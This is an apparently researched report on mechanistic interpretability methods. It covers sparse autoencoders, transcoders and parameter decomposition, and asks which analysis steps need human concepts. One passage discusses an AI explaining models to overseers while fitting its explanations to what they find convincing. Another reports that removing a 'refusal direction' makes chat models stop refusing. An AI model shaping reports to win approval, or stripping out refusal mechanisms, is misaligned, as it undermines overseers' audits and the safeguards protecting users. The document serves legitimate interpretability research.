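# Structure and meaning in language model interpretability: which steps need human concepts

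## The steps of the work and how to tell whether one needs meaning

Interpretability research on language models studies what happens inside a model between its input and output text. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that training has adjusted until the network predicts text well. No programmer chose those weights, and nobody can tell just by looking at them why a model gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch this report covers, looks for the causal mechanisms inside the network. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a practical reason for this work: newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may miss more.

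Much of this work is arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Some of it is a person reading a list of words and noting that they all relate to rivers. Most studies combine the two. The question is which steps need someone who understands what the words mean, and which would work just as well without that person.

### How a language model computes

Before the model runs, a fixed program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (short words, or pieces of longer ones) and replaces each with its index in a vocabulary. The model looks up each index in a table to get a vector, often several thousand numbers long. Each layer in a stack then reads this vector and adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the usual reference for this description.

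Each layer writes twice. Let $x_i^{(l)}$ be the residual stream for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. In the notation of *From Directions to Cones* (2025), the two updates are:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

Attention carries information between positions, so token $i$ can receive information from earlier tokens as well as from itself. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, and nearly everything that follows begins with collecting activations.

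After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function named softmax converts them into probabilities for the next token. Because layers only add, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything that the attention and MLP blocks wrote. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out the consequence: a token's logit is that sum multiplied by the token's own column of the unembedding matrix, so it splits into one contribution per block. (Real models also rescale the vector just before this, which makes the bookkeeping messier.)

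The neurons sit inside the MLP. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives the formula in its simple form:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{down} \cdot f(W_{up}^{\top} x)$$

Each column of $W_{up}$ belongs to one neuron and acts as a pattern. The model takes the dot product of the incoming vector with this pattern and applies the nonlinear function $f$ to get a single number, the neuron's value. It then multiplies the neuron's column of $W_{down}$ by this value and adds the result to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) points out that the column of $W_{down}$ is fixed. Context determines how much of it the neuron adds, and with which sign.

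### Why researchers left the neuron, and why some are going back

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) explained that this was why the field had mostly given up on neurons.

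The leading explanation was superposition. A network with more concepts to represent than neurons can still represent them all if each concept gets a direction in the space of activations and the directions are nearly perpendicular. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains this to lay readers with five concepts on two neurons. The concepts can be drawn as five arrows from one point on a sheet of paper, 72 degrees apart. They can be told apart as long as few are active at once. But neighboring arrows overlap (the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31), and each neuron helps represent at least four of the five concepts, so one neuron's activity doesn't show which concept is present. In thousands of dimensions there is room for far more directions with much smaller overlaps.

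If that is right, the parts to look for are directions. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each learned direction is called a feature, and its coefficient measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation.

The word "feature" is ambiguous because people also use it for the thing in the world that the direction supposedly stands for. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow philosophy's distinction between the vehicle (the internal component) and the content (what it represents). It is safest to use "feature" only for the vehicle, which is a unit of analysis whether or not it has a name. A label is then a verbal description of what the feature responds to or what it makes the model do. A feature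 may not have a single content. For example, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths.

In autumn 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for the case against neurons, including a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, apparently stored there for later neurons to read. On a second look, nothing downstream reads that combination of neurons. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative values, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

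*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its output is clear even though its inputs seem unrelated.

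The older view persists. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from polysemantic neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position, expecting superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP.

Measuring how many neurons a model needs, or disputing the result, does not require understanding the text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron values in one model to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted the neurons needed at that same 2.9% increase in 23 open models. Between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token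 fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

The 90% figure, by contrast, depends on someone's decision about what counts as one job. Tigges and colleagues concede that whether a neuron counts as mixed depends on what one takes to be a single concept. For example, the weights don't determine whether "John" is one concept or two.

### From parts to an explanation

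A list of a model's parts explains little without an account of how they connect. A circuit is the small part of a model's computation that is responsible for one behavior. In a joint review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas become active first, followed by features that push the output toward "Austin". The circuit also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin. The evidence comes from an attribution graph, a network of the features active on one prompt, whose edges measure how much each feature contributes to the next.

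This kind of reverse engineering has three steps: decomposition, description and validation. Researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. One test is ablation, which means setting a part to zero or to its average value to see what changes. If the description fails the test, they revise it or divide the network differently.

Concept-based methods work in the opposite direction from reverse engineering. The researcher picks a human concept, such as honesty, gathers examples with and without it, and trains a probe, a simple classifier that looks for the concept in the activations. Lindsey and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, with one good for generating hypotheses and the other for testing them. But the approaches require very different things of the operator, the person or AI system that carries out the work. To build a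 probe for honesty, the operator must know what honesty is before the first calculation. Reverse engineering lets the operator start without human concepts, but it is much less clear how far the work can go before they are needed.

To find out, one has to cut the work finer:

1. Learn a dictionary of features from a large collection of activations.
2. Check whether those features are good units.
3. Compute a graph of how the features affect one another on a given prompt.
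4. Choose a behavior to explain, and ablate parts of the model to see which ones it depends on.
5. Name the features.
6. Group features that play the same role.
7. Judge which features matter.

Learning and checking a dictionary is decomposition, naming and grouping its features is description, and ablation is the main form of validation. The graph falls between decomposition and description. Judging which features matter is not part of any of the three steps. People make that judgment because they want something from the result.

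### The token-renaming test

A step is structural if its result depends only on numbers, so that an operator who knows no human concepts can carry it out. It is semantic if the operator must recognize a human concept or judge what matters to people. We can tell which kind a step is by imagining that every token is replaced with an arbitrary code number and the work is given to an operator who knows no language. If the step would still give the same result, it is structural.

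The model works on index numbers, so renaming the tokens doesn't affect its computation. Let $\pi$ be any permutation of the vocabulary, and suppose we reorder the embedding table and the unembedding matrix to match, so that token $\pi(t)$ gets the vector that $t$ used to have. If the input is relabeled in the same way, every activation stays the same, and the logit of $\pi(w)$ equals the old logit of $w$. Any calculation that uses only activations and logits therefore gives the same answer, apart from the new names, although the operator can no longer read what the tokens mean.

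Computing an average activation is clearly a structural step. It consists of adding up the vectors at one layer for, say, ten thousand tokens and dividing by ten thousand, and the codes don't affect either operation.

Suppose the step is to write the label "rivers" for a hypothetical feature that is active on "Danube", "Nile", "estuary" and "upstream". After the renaming, the operator sees 40217, 3381, 977 and 15002, and can copy the list correctly but can't get the word "rivers" from it. The renaming preserves patterns in which codes tend to occur together, and a clever operator might make some progress with those. But writing the label is a semantic step, because it requires a link from the codes back to the world.

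Many procedures include both structural and semantic steps under this test. *KnowledgeDebugger* describes a popular one, which multiplies an activation from the middle of the network by the unembedding matrix, then sorts the vocabulary by score to show which tokens the activation is closest to. The multiplication and sorting are structural, but concluding from the top tokens that the model has reached "Texas" by that point is semantic.

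Having a language model do the reading saves people many hours, but the step is still semantic. Tigges and colleagues have AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and a second model, given only a description, can tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. No person has to read anything in this process. But the agents learned concepts such as "river" from human writing, and like a person, they could not interpret a page of code numbers. A language model that writes labels therefore counts as an operator with human concepts.

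### Where human knowledge gets in

A step can pass the test and still depend heavily on human knowledge, partly through its materials. People wrote the text the model runs on, and the tokenizer's vocabulary reflects their languages and spelling. Renaming the tokens leaves those patterns in place, so an average activation over legal contracts will differ from one over love letters, regardless of what the operator knows.

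Meaning also enters through the design of the method. Someone decided that a good description of an activation uses few features, chose the size of the dictionary, and judged a 2.9% rise in error to be small. Williams and colleagues argue that every decomposition is a tool "shaped by the goals of the inquiry" rather than a neutral record of structure. That seems right, but these choices come before the step, and once they are made, an operator without concepts can run the procedure.

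Recognizing a concept and judging what matters are different, because the operator has to do them during the step. For example, someone chose to study the Dallas prompt out of all possible prompts. Lindsey lists finding the root causes of unwanted behavior among the Anthropic team's current priorities, and no calculation on activations can reveal which behaviors people do not want. Under the test, a step needs meaning if it requires this kind of recognition or judgment. Human influence through materials and design does not count, so "structural" does not mean free of human influence.

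Recognition requires different kinds of knowledge for different features. To label a feature "rivers", an operator needs to know something about the world. Labeling one "deceit" or "intention" requires knowledge of people, or at least of minds, including what someone believes and what someone else wants them to believe. Williams and colleagues count it as an open philosophical problem what deception is and whether current models have the mental states that lying requires, a difficulty that doesn't arise with rivers. The distinction is not sharp, however. That "John the Ripper" is the name of a password-cracking program seems like a plain fact about the world, but the program exists because people choose bad passwords and other people want to discover them.

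### Why the line matters

One reason is labor. A structural step takes computing time, but a step that needs meaning requires someone to read and understand the parts. If the largest Gemma 3 model needs some 286,000 neurons for a single token, that reading soon becomes the bottleneck, even when machines do it.

Another reason to know which steps are semantic is to know where to look for errors, since these steps can go wrong even when every number is right. The automatic description of the "John" neuron covers only when the neuron is active, and it does not mention John. Cammarata describes a "Titanic" neuron that seemed to have other, unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the labeling tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. If Cammarata is right about the car and the dogs, a mistaken reading of one circuit helped steer a whole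 field for years.

The last reason is a proposal about who should do safety research. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urge caution about advanced AI systems that model human preferences or human thinking, and call for more work on systems that don't. Their main argument is that human models make audits less reliable. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and people inspect the plan. If the system has no model of people, the plan looking good is decent evidence that it is good. If the system does model people, it may have fitted the plan to what they approve of, so their approval is weaker evidence. They add that a system that models people is closer to one that manipulates them.

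Their examples don't include interpretability, but the argument readily applies to it. If an AI system explains another model to its overseers and can predict which explanations they will find convincing, its explanations are poor evidence about that model. A system without that ability could apparently do the structural steps. Kumar and Garrabrant say that avoiding human models requires well-specified tasks that do not depend on humans, and a step that passes the renaming test comes fairly close to meeting that requirement.

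They also point out the most serious difficulty here, which is that even abstract tasks leak information about the people who set them. A language model is an extreme case, since its weights come from training on an enormous amount of human writing. An operator could start with no concept of a person, carry out only structural steps on such a model, and still learn a good deal about people. The renaming test establishes only what an operator needs to know at the start, so it can't rule out this kind of learning.

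## Learning a dictionary of features

In 1997, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed dictionary learning, the method behind sparse autoencoders, as an account of how the visual cortex might encode images. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most popular way to break up a network without human labels. The training uses only numbers, but the choice of text to train on is harder to separate from meaning.

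### Collecting activations and training

The first step is to run the model over a large body of text, the corpus, and save its activations. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a full recipe for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Their corpus mixes pretraining text, written-out reasoning and examples of following instructions in the ratio 5:2:1. They keep at most 512 randomly chosen tokens from each text and put the activation vectors in a buffer that holds 163,840 tokens. They draw training batches from the buffer at random, so each batch mixes many texts. They discard any token whose vector is more than 20 times longer than average, which in practice means the first token of each text. The whole run uses 3.2 billion tokens.

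The next stage is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the saved vectors. Let $x$ be an activation of $d$ numbers, and let the dictionary have $h$ features, with $h$ usually much larger than $d$. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, the SAE computes

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

The first half is the encoder. Each row of $W_{enc}$ is a pattern that the SAE compares with the activation, and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ turns most of the results into zeros. What remains in $a$ are the coefficients, one per feature. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction (a column of $W_{dec}$) by its coefficient and adds everything up. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to reduce a loss:

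$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(a)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, which grows as more features become active. Most recipes add a small third term to revive dead features, which no longer activate on any input.

Early SAEs used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and took $S(a)$ to be the sum of the coefficients. That penalty has an unwanted side effect: it shrinks the coefficients of the features that ought to be active. Two newer selection rules avoid this. TopK keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher fixes the number of active features directly and needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold $\tau$ and passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds the threshold:

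$$\text{JumpReLU}_\tau(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary from token to token, but it still needs a sparsity penalty, and the researcher can't tell beforehand how many features a given penalty will leave active. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active features per token with JumpReLU and got 452.

After training, it is easy to compute an activation's coefficients by feeding it to the encoder. Feature 1,207 might have a coefficient of 3.1 and feature 20,455 a coefficient of 0.8, with almost all the others at zero.

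### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows what an SAE gets right and where it slips. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the model represents three concepts, with the directions

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Each direction has length 1, and they point 120 degrees apart. In this example, the SAE uses these true directions as both its decoder columns and its encoder rows, with zero biases and a ReLU.

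The input $(2, 0)$ is the first concept at strength 2. Its dot products with the three encoder rows are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the coefficients are 2, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exactly $(2, 0)$.

The SAE reconstructs the sum of the first two directions, $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, less accurately. The sum's dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the coefficients are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while the true ones are 1, 1 and 0. The SAE activates the right features at half their true strength, so the reconstruction, $(\tfrac{1}{4}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{4})$, is half as long as it should be. The squared error is 0.25, a quarter of the input's squared length.

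The cause is overlap. The first encoder row responds to $d_1$ with 1, but it also responds to $d_2$ with $d_1 \cdot d_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, and the two add up to 0.5. In general, if the true coefficients are $c_j$, encoder row $i$ gives

$$z_i = c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

before the ReLU. With perpendicular directions the sum vanishes and every coefficient is right. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build a reference SAE in the same way for their main experiments, with encoder rows equal to the true directions, and there the directions are perpendicular. In a real model the overlaps are much smaller, but many more features are active at once.

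Training can partly compensate by adjusting the encoder. If we multiply the encoder rows by 2/3 and set each encoder bias to 2/3, both inputs get their true coefficients. But encoding $d_1$ alone then gives coefficients of 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3 instead of 1, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is still perfect because $d_2 + d_3 = -d_1$, so the surplus cancels. With squared error alone, training could therefore settle on this solution, even though two of the three active features are spurious. The sparsity penalty discourages it, because these coefficients add up to 2 and the correct ones to 1.

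### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one place in the network, but not what the next block does with it. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but it reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, found that inserting its transcoders into a 2-billion-parameter model raised the model's prediction loss more than inserting SAEs that reconstructed the MLP output from itself. Interpretability researchers often accept the higher loss because a transcoder's features replace the MLP's computation, which makes the effect of one feature on another much easier to calculate.

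A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends this to all the MLPs at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If a model builds up the same contribution over ten layers, one feature can account for it where separate transcoders would need ten. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the CLT as follows. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. Then

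$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

There is a separate decoder matrix for every pair of a layer read and a layer written. For 36 layers that makes 666 matrices. The loss again has an error term and a sparsity term, now summed over $L$ layers and $N$ features per layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

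Here $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ concatenates all the vectors that feature $i$ writes, so its length times the coefficient measures the feature's total contribution. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

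The simplest TopK version of a CLT gives every layer the same number of active features, although middle layers are much harder to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues instead rank the features of all 36 layers together for each token and keep the 360 that would write the most. Layer 16 then averaged 14.4 active features and the last layer 0.9. The share of variance left unexplained fell only slightly, from 27.64% to 27.07%. JumpReLU did worse, leaving 32.17% of the variance unexplained and 41% of its features dead, compared with about 3% dead for the TopK versions.

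### Renumbering the tokens before training

The steps so far are all arithmetic, which suggests that learning a dictionary passes the token-renaming test. Renumbering the tokens doesn't change any activations, and the SAE is trained only on activations.

Let $\theta_t$ stand for all the SAE's weights after $t$ training steps, and $X_t$ for the batch of activations used at that step. In its simplest form, a step with learning rate $\eta$ is

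$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t; X_t)$$

Suppose two operators start from the same random weights and take the same texts in the same order, one with ordinary tokens and the other with code numbers. Their first batches are identical, so their gradients and their weights after one step are too. The same is true of every later step, even with optimizers that keep running averages of earlier gradients, because those averages also match. The operators therefore finish with the same encoder, decoder and coefficients for every token of the corpus. This also applies to transcoders and CLTs, whose data are MLP inputs and outputs, because renumbering the tokens doesn't change those either.

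Cleaning the data doesn't need human concepts either. Researchers can remove tokens with unusually long vectors by measuring the lengths, without knowing that these are the first tokens of their texts.

### What the corpus leaves out

One could object that meaning came in before the first step, with whoever picked the texts.

The best-known evidence comes from Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features each on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, using the same settings. One was trained on 400 million tokens of the Pile, a standard pretraining corpus, and the other on 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations. They tested whether each dictionary could rebuild the model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average activation at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless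 ones. Earlier work had shown that removing this direction makes models stop refusing.

The chat dictionary did much better. One of its features approximated the refusal direction so well that the Pile dictionary needed more than 32 features to beat it. The chat dictionary's leading features were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, while one of the Pile dictionary's leading features was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Removing the direction of one chat feature from the model prevented refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The corpus mattered more than the model, since a dictionary trained on chat text with the base model, before its chat training, beat one trained on the Pile with the chat model.

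Kissane and colleagues suggest that dictionaries trained on general text can miss refusal because it is rare there. The loss is an average over the corpus, so a feature that would help on one token in a million hardly reduces it, and training learns other features instead. That explanation seems right to me as far as it goes, and it needs no appeal to meaning. Their result is interim, though, and comes from one small model with one dictionary per corpus. Training on general text can also produce refusal features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a TopK dictionary, trained on such text, with a set of features for the language of refusals: hedging, apology, official politeness and the opening word. The same dictionary had no feature that marked confabulation (making up an answer).

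How much this counts against the structural verdict depends on how the operator picks the corpus. Someone who knows no language can still use a default, such as the model's own pretraining text. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) uses no outside corpus at all and trains dictionaries on text the model generates. But tuning the corpus for a purpose can require understanding the text. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) raised the share of conversations in its training mix because its safety benchmarks consist of conversations, and says the best mix "remains unclear". An operator who had only code numbers would have had no reason to make that change.

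Such an operator could use error measurements as a partial substitute. On chat text, the Pile dictionary of Kissane and colleagues explained 75% of the variance, while their chat dictionary explained 81%. By comparing error across batches of text, the operator could notice the gap and add more of the poorly covered kind. But the gap doesn't show that the missing features concern refusal, or that refusal matters more than chemistry.

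### Why the parts should be sparse

Human purposes also enter through the sparsity penalty. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the method relies on the assumption that sparser decompositions are easier to interpret, which may be false. A strong enough penalty can split one concept across several features, or stop a general feature from activating on inputs where a more specific one does.

The sparsity penalty can also produce false features. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the first two concepts often occur together. Adding a fourth direction, $d_1 + d_2$, lets the dictionary represent the pair with one active feature instead of the two true ones. This lowers the penalty, but the dictionary now contains a single feature for a combination that the model builds from two parts.

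Sparsity also has a second justification, which doesn't depend on human readers. When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many weighted sums of directions give the same activation, and sparsity is a way to choose among them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a theorem by David Donoho and Michael Elad that gives a condition for the sparsest sum to be unique. A sum is guaranteed to be the only one that sparse if it has fewer than $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$ active features, where $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the guarantee covers one active feature but not two. The sum $d_1 + d_2$ also equals $-d_3$, which uses a single feature, and only the ReLU rules this out, because it doesn't allow negative coefficients.

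Researchers may have adopted the sparsity penalty hoping it would produce readable features, but it also reflects a mathematical assumption that the model uses few directions at a time. Either way, the assumption is part of the method's design, so it doesn't make the step semantic.

### Which settings numbers can fix

Sparsity is the setting with the best numerical guide. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from 50 known directions, with 11 active on average. An SAE with a limit of 11 active features recovered the directions, but an SAE with a limit of 5 combined correlated ones. The second SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same limit. Training that rewards low error therefore favors the wrong dictionary when the limit is too tight.

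This is a problem for the usual way of comparing methods, by their error at a given sparsity. Zhuo and colleagues rely partly on that comparison, so their lower error is weak evidence that their features are closer to the model's own.

The proposed remedy needs no labels. Mixed features share ingredients, so their directions overlap more. One can train SAEs at several sparsity levels and compute the average overlap between pairs of decoder directions:

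$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(W_{dec,i},\, W_{dec,j})\big|$$

On the artificial data, the overlap was lowest at 11 active features, the correct number. On layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply below about 200 active features, and the SAEs also did best around that number on a benchmark of more than 100 labeled classification tasks. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features. But the overlap can barely change over a wide range of values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it mainly to rule out values that are too low.

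Width, the number of features per layer, is harder to choose. Each time Zhuo and colleagues doubled it, unexplained variance fell by about 11%, across the range they tried. This trend has no natural stopping point, so researchers choose a width based on their computing budget. Sharkey and colleagues note that, at the extreme, a dictionary would have one feature for every data point, which would explain nothing.

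An operator can avoid choosing a layer by covering all of them, as a CLT does. Researchers who train on one layer mostly follow rules of thumb. Kissane and colleagues used the middle layer, and *FaithfulSAE* usually used a layer three quarters of the way through the model to get sufficiently complex features. An operator could follow either rule without reading any text.

The corpus is the only exception. An operator can use numbers to choose a default and find badly covered text, but must judge which rare concepts are worth including.

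### Splitting the weights instead

Sharkey and colleagues also raise the more basic complaint that a network's mechanisms are in its weights, while activations are only what those mechanisms work on. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights directly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made an early version need less compute and depend less on its settings, but demonstrated it on small models with known mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a successor, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), to a complete but tiny language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

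VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, each the product of a column and a row:

$$W^l \approx \sum_c U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction, given by $V_c^l$, and writes another, given by $U_c^l$. A second network estimates how much each piece matters for each token, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 0, removing some or all of the piece should not change the model's output. Training checks this by multiplying each piece by a mask $m$ between $g$ and 1 and comparing the output with the original.

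The requirement is that *any* combination of unimportant pieces can go. Suppose two pieces cancel each other out. Removing both does no harm, but removing one does, so both count as important. There are far too many combinations to try, so VPD draws some masks at random and searches for others that do the most damage. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{VPD} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{stoch} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{imp} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{freq} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

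The first two terms measure how much the output changes under the damaging and the random masks. The third keeps the number of important pieces small. The fourth adds a penalty for pieces that matter on many tokens, which discourages two unrelated mechanisms from sharing one piece. The last pushes the sum of the pieces toward the original weights.

This training also passes the renaming test, because the distance between two outputs is a sum over the vocabulary, and renumbering the tokens only changes the order of the terms. The reason for wanting few pieces differs a little from the usual one for SAEs, since it concerns networks rather than readers. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a network that used all its mechanisms on every input would have no separable parts to find.

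About 10,000 pieces stayed in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. With only the important pieces switched on, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. The decomposition held up moderately against a 20-step search for damaging masks, with a divergence of 0.83 from the original output. At 160 steps the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67, so a longer search still finds combinations of "unimportant" pieces that matter a great deal. VPD had lower error than transcoders and CLTs at a given sparsity when each method used its usual objective, but not under matched objectives.

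VPD has been difficult to scale up. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to single weight matrices from larger models. They then asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five texts, four on which the same piece was active and one on which a different piece was active. VPD's pieces scored 20% on Gemma-2-2B, the same as guessing, and 22% on Qwen-3-8B. Pieces from their own method, ASPD, scored 62% and 57%.

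ASPD learns an SAE and a weight decomposition together, with one shared set of switches. When feature $c$ is active, piece $c$ is on. If $y$ is the true output of the weight matrix, $\hat{y}$ the output rebuilt from the active pieces, $r$ an activation and $\hat{r}$ its reconstruction from the features, the loss for one token is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ASPD} = \|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda_{act}\|r - \hat{r}\|_2^2 + \lambda_{sparse}\mathcal{L}_{sparse}$$

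The first term gives a training signal directly at the matrix, whereas VPD relies on changes in the model's final output. That may be why ASPD works better on deep models, but it can't be the whole explanation, because adding the same term to VPD raised its score on Qwen-3-8B only to 24%.

Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation. If a piece switches on exactly when the activation along the direction it reads exceeds a threshold, its contribution is a JumpReLU coefficient times a written direction, as in a transcoder. Their transcoder version scored 60% on Qwen-3-8B, slightly above ASPD, but only 29% on Gemma-2-2B. ASPD's pieces are far easier to read than VPD's, but unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't require them to add up to the original weights or survive removal in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped those terms from the objective because they had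 mixed or negative effects in tests.

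## Judging whether the units are the right ones

Training an SAE always produces a dictionary, whether or not the model uses the directions in it. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare the dictionary with, so researchers rely on indirect checks. Some of these checks require only arithmetic, while others need a person or a language model to recognize concepts.

### Checks that use only numbers

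The most common measure is explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a dictionary that always returns the average activation scores 0. Researchers report this score together with the number of active features per token, because a dictionary allowed more active features will nearly always score higher.

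A reconstruction can be close to the original and still lose something the model needs. To test for that, researchers put $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, let the model carry on, and measure its prediction loss. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so code numbers would serve as well as words. Many papers then report the share of loss recovered, relative to setting the activation to zero:

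$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{SAE}}{L_{zero} - L_{original}}$$

This number can make a dictionary look better than it is. Suppose the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 12.0 when the activation is set to zero, and is 3.3 with the SAE inserted. The recovered share is 8.7/9.0, or 97%, but the 0.3 rise in loss may undo a large part of the model's training, since the last small improvements in loss take the most compute. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a model performing about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

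Description length combines accuracy and sparsity in one number. Kola Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed in 2024 to judge a dictionary by how many bits it takes to encode the activations with it. In a dictionary of 65,536 features, identifying an active feature takes 16 bits and its coefficient takes perhaps 8 more, so 100 active features take 2,400 bits. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active feature, so the larger dictionary gives a shorter description only if it needs fewer than 96 active features for the same accuracy. The count should also include the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself, because otherwise the measure would favor extremely large dictionaries.

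Two other checks also need no language. One is to retrain the SAE from different random starting weights and see whether the same features appear. The other is to train it on artificial activations built from known features and count how many it finds.

### The labels behind SAEBench

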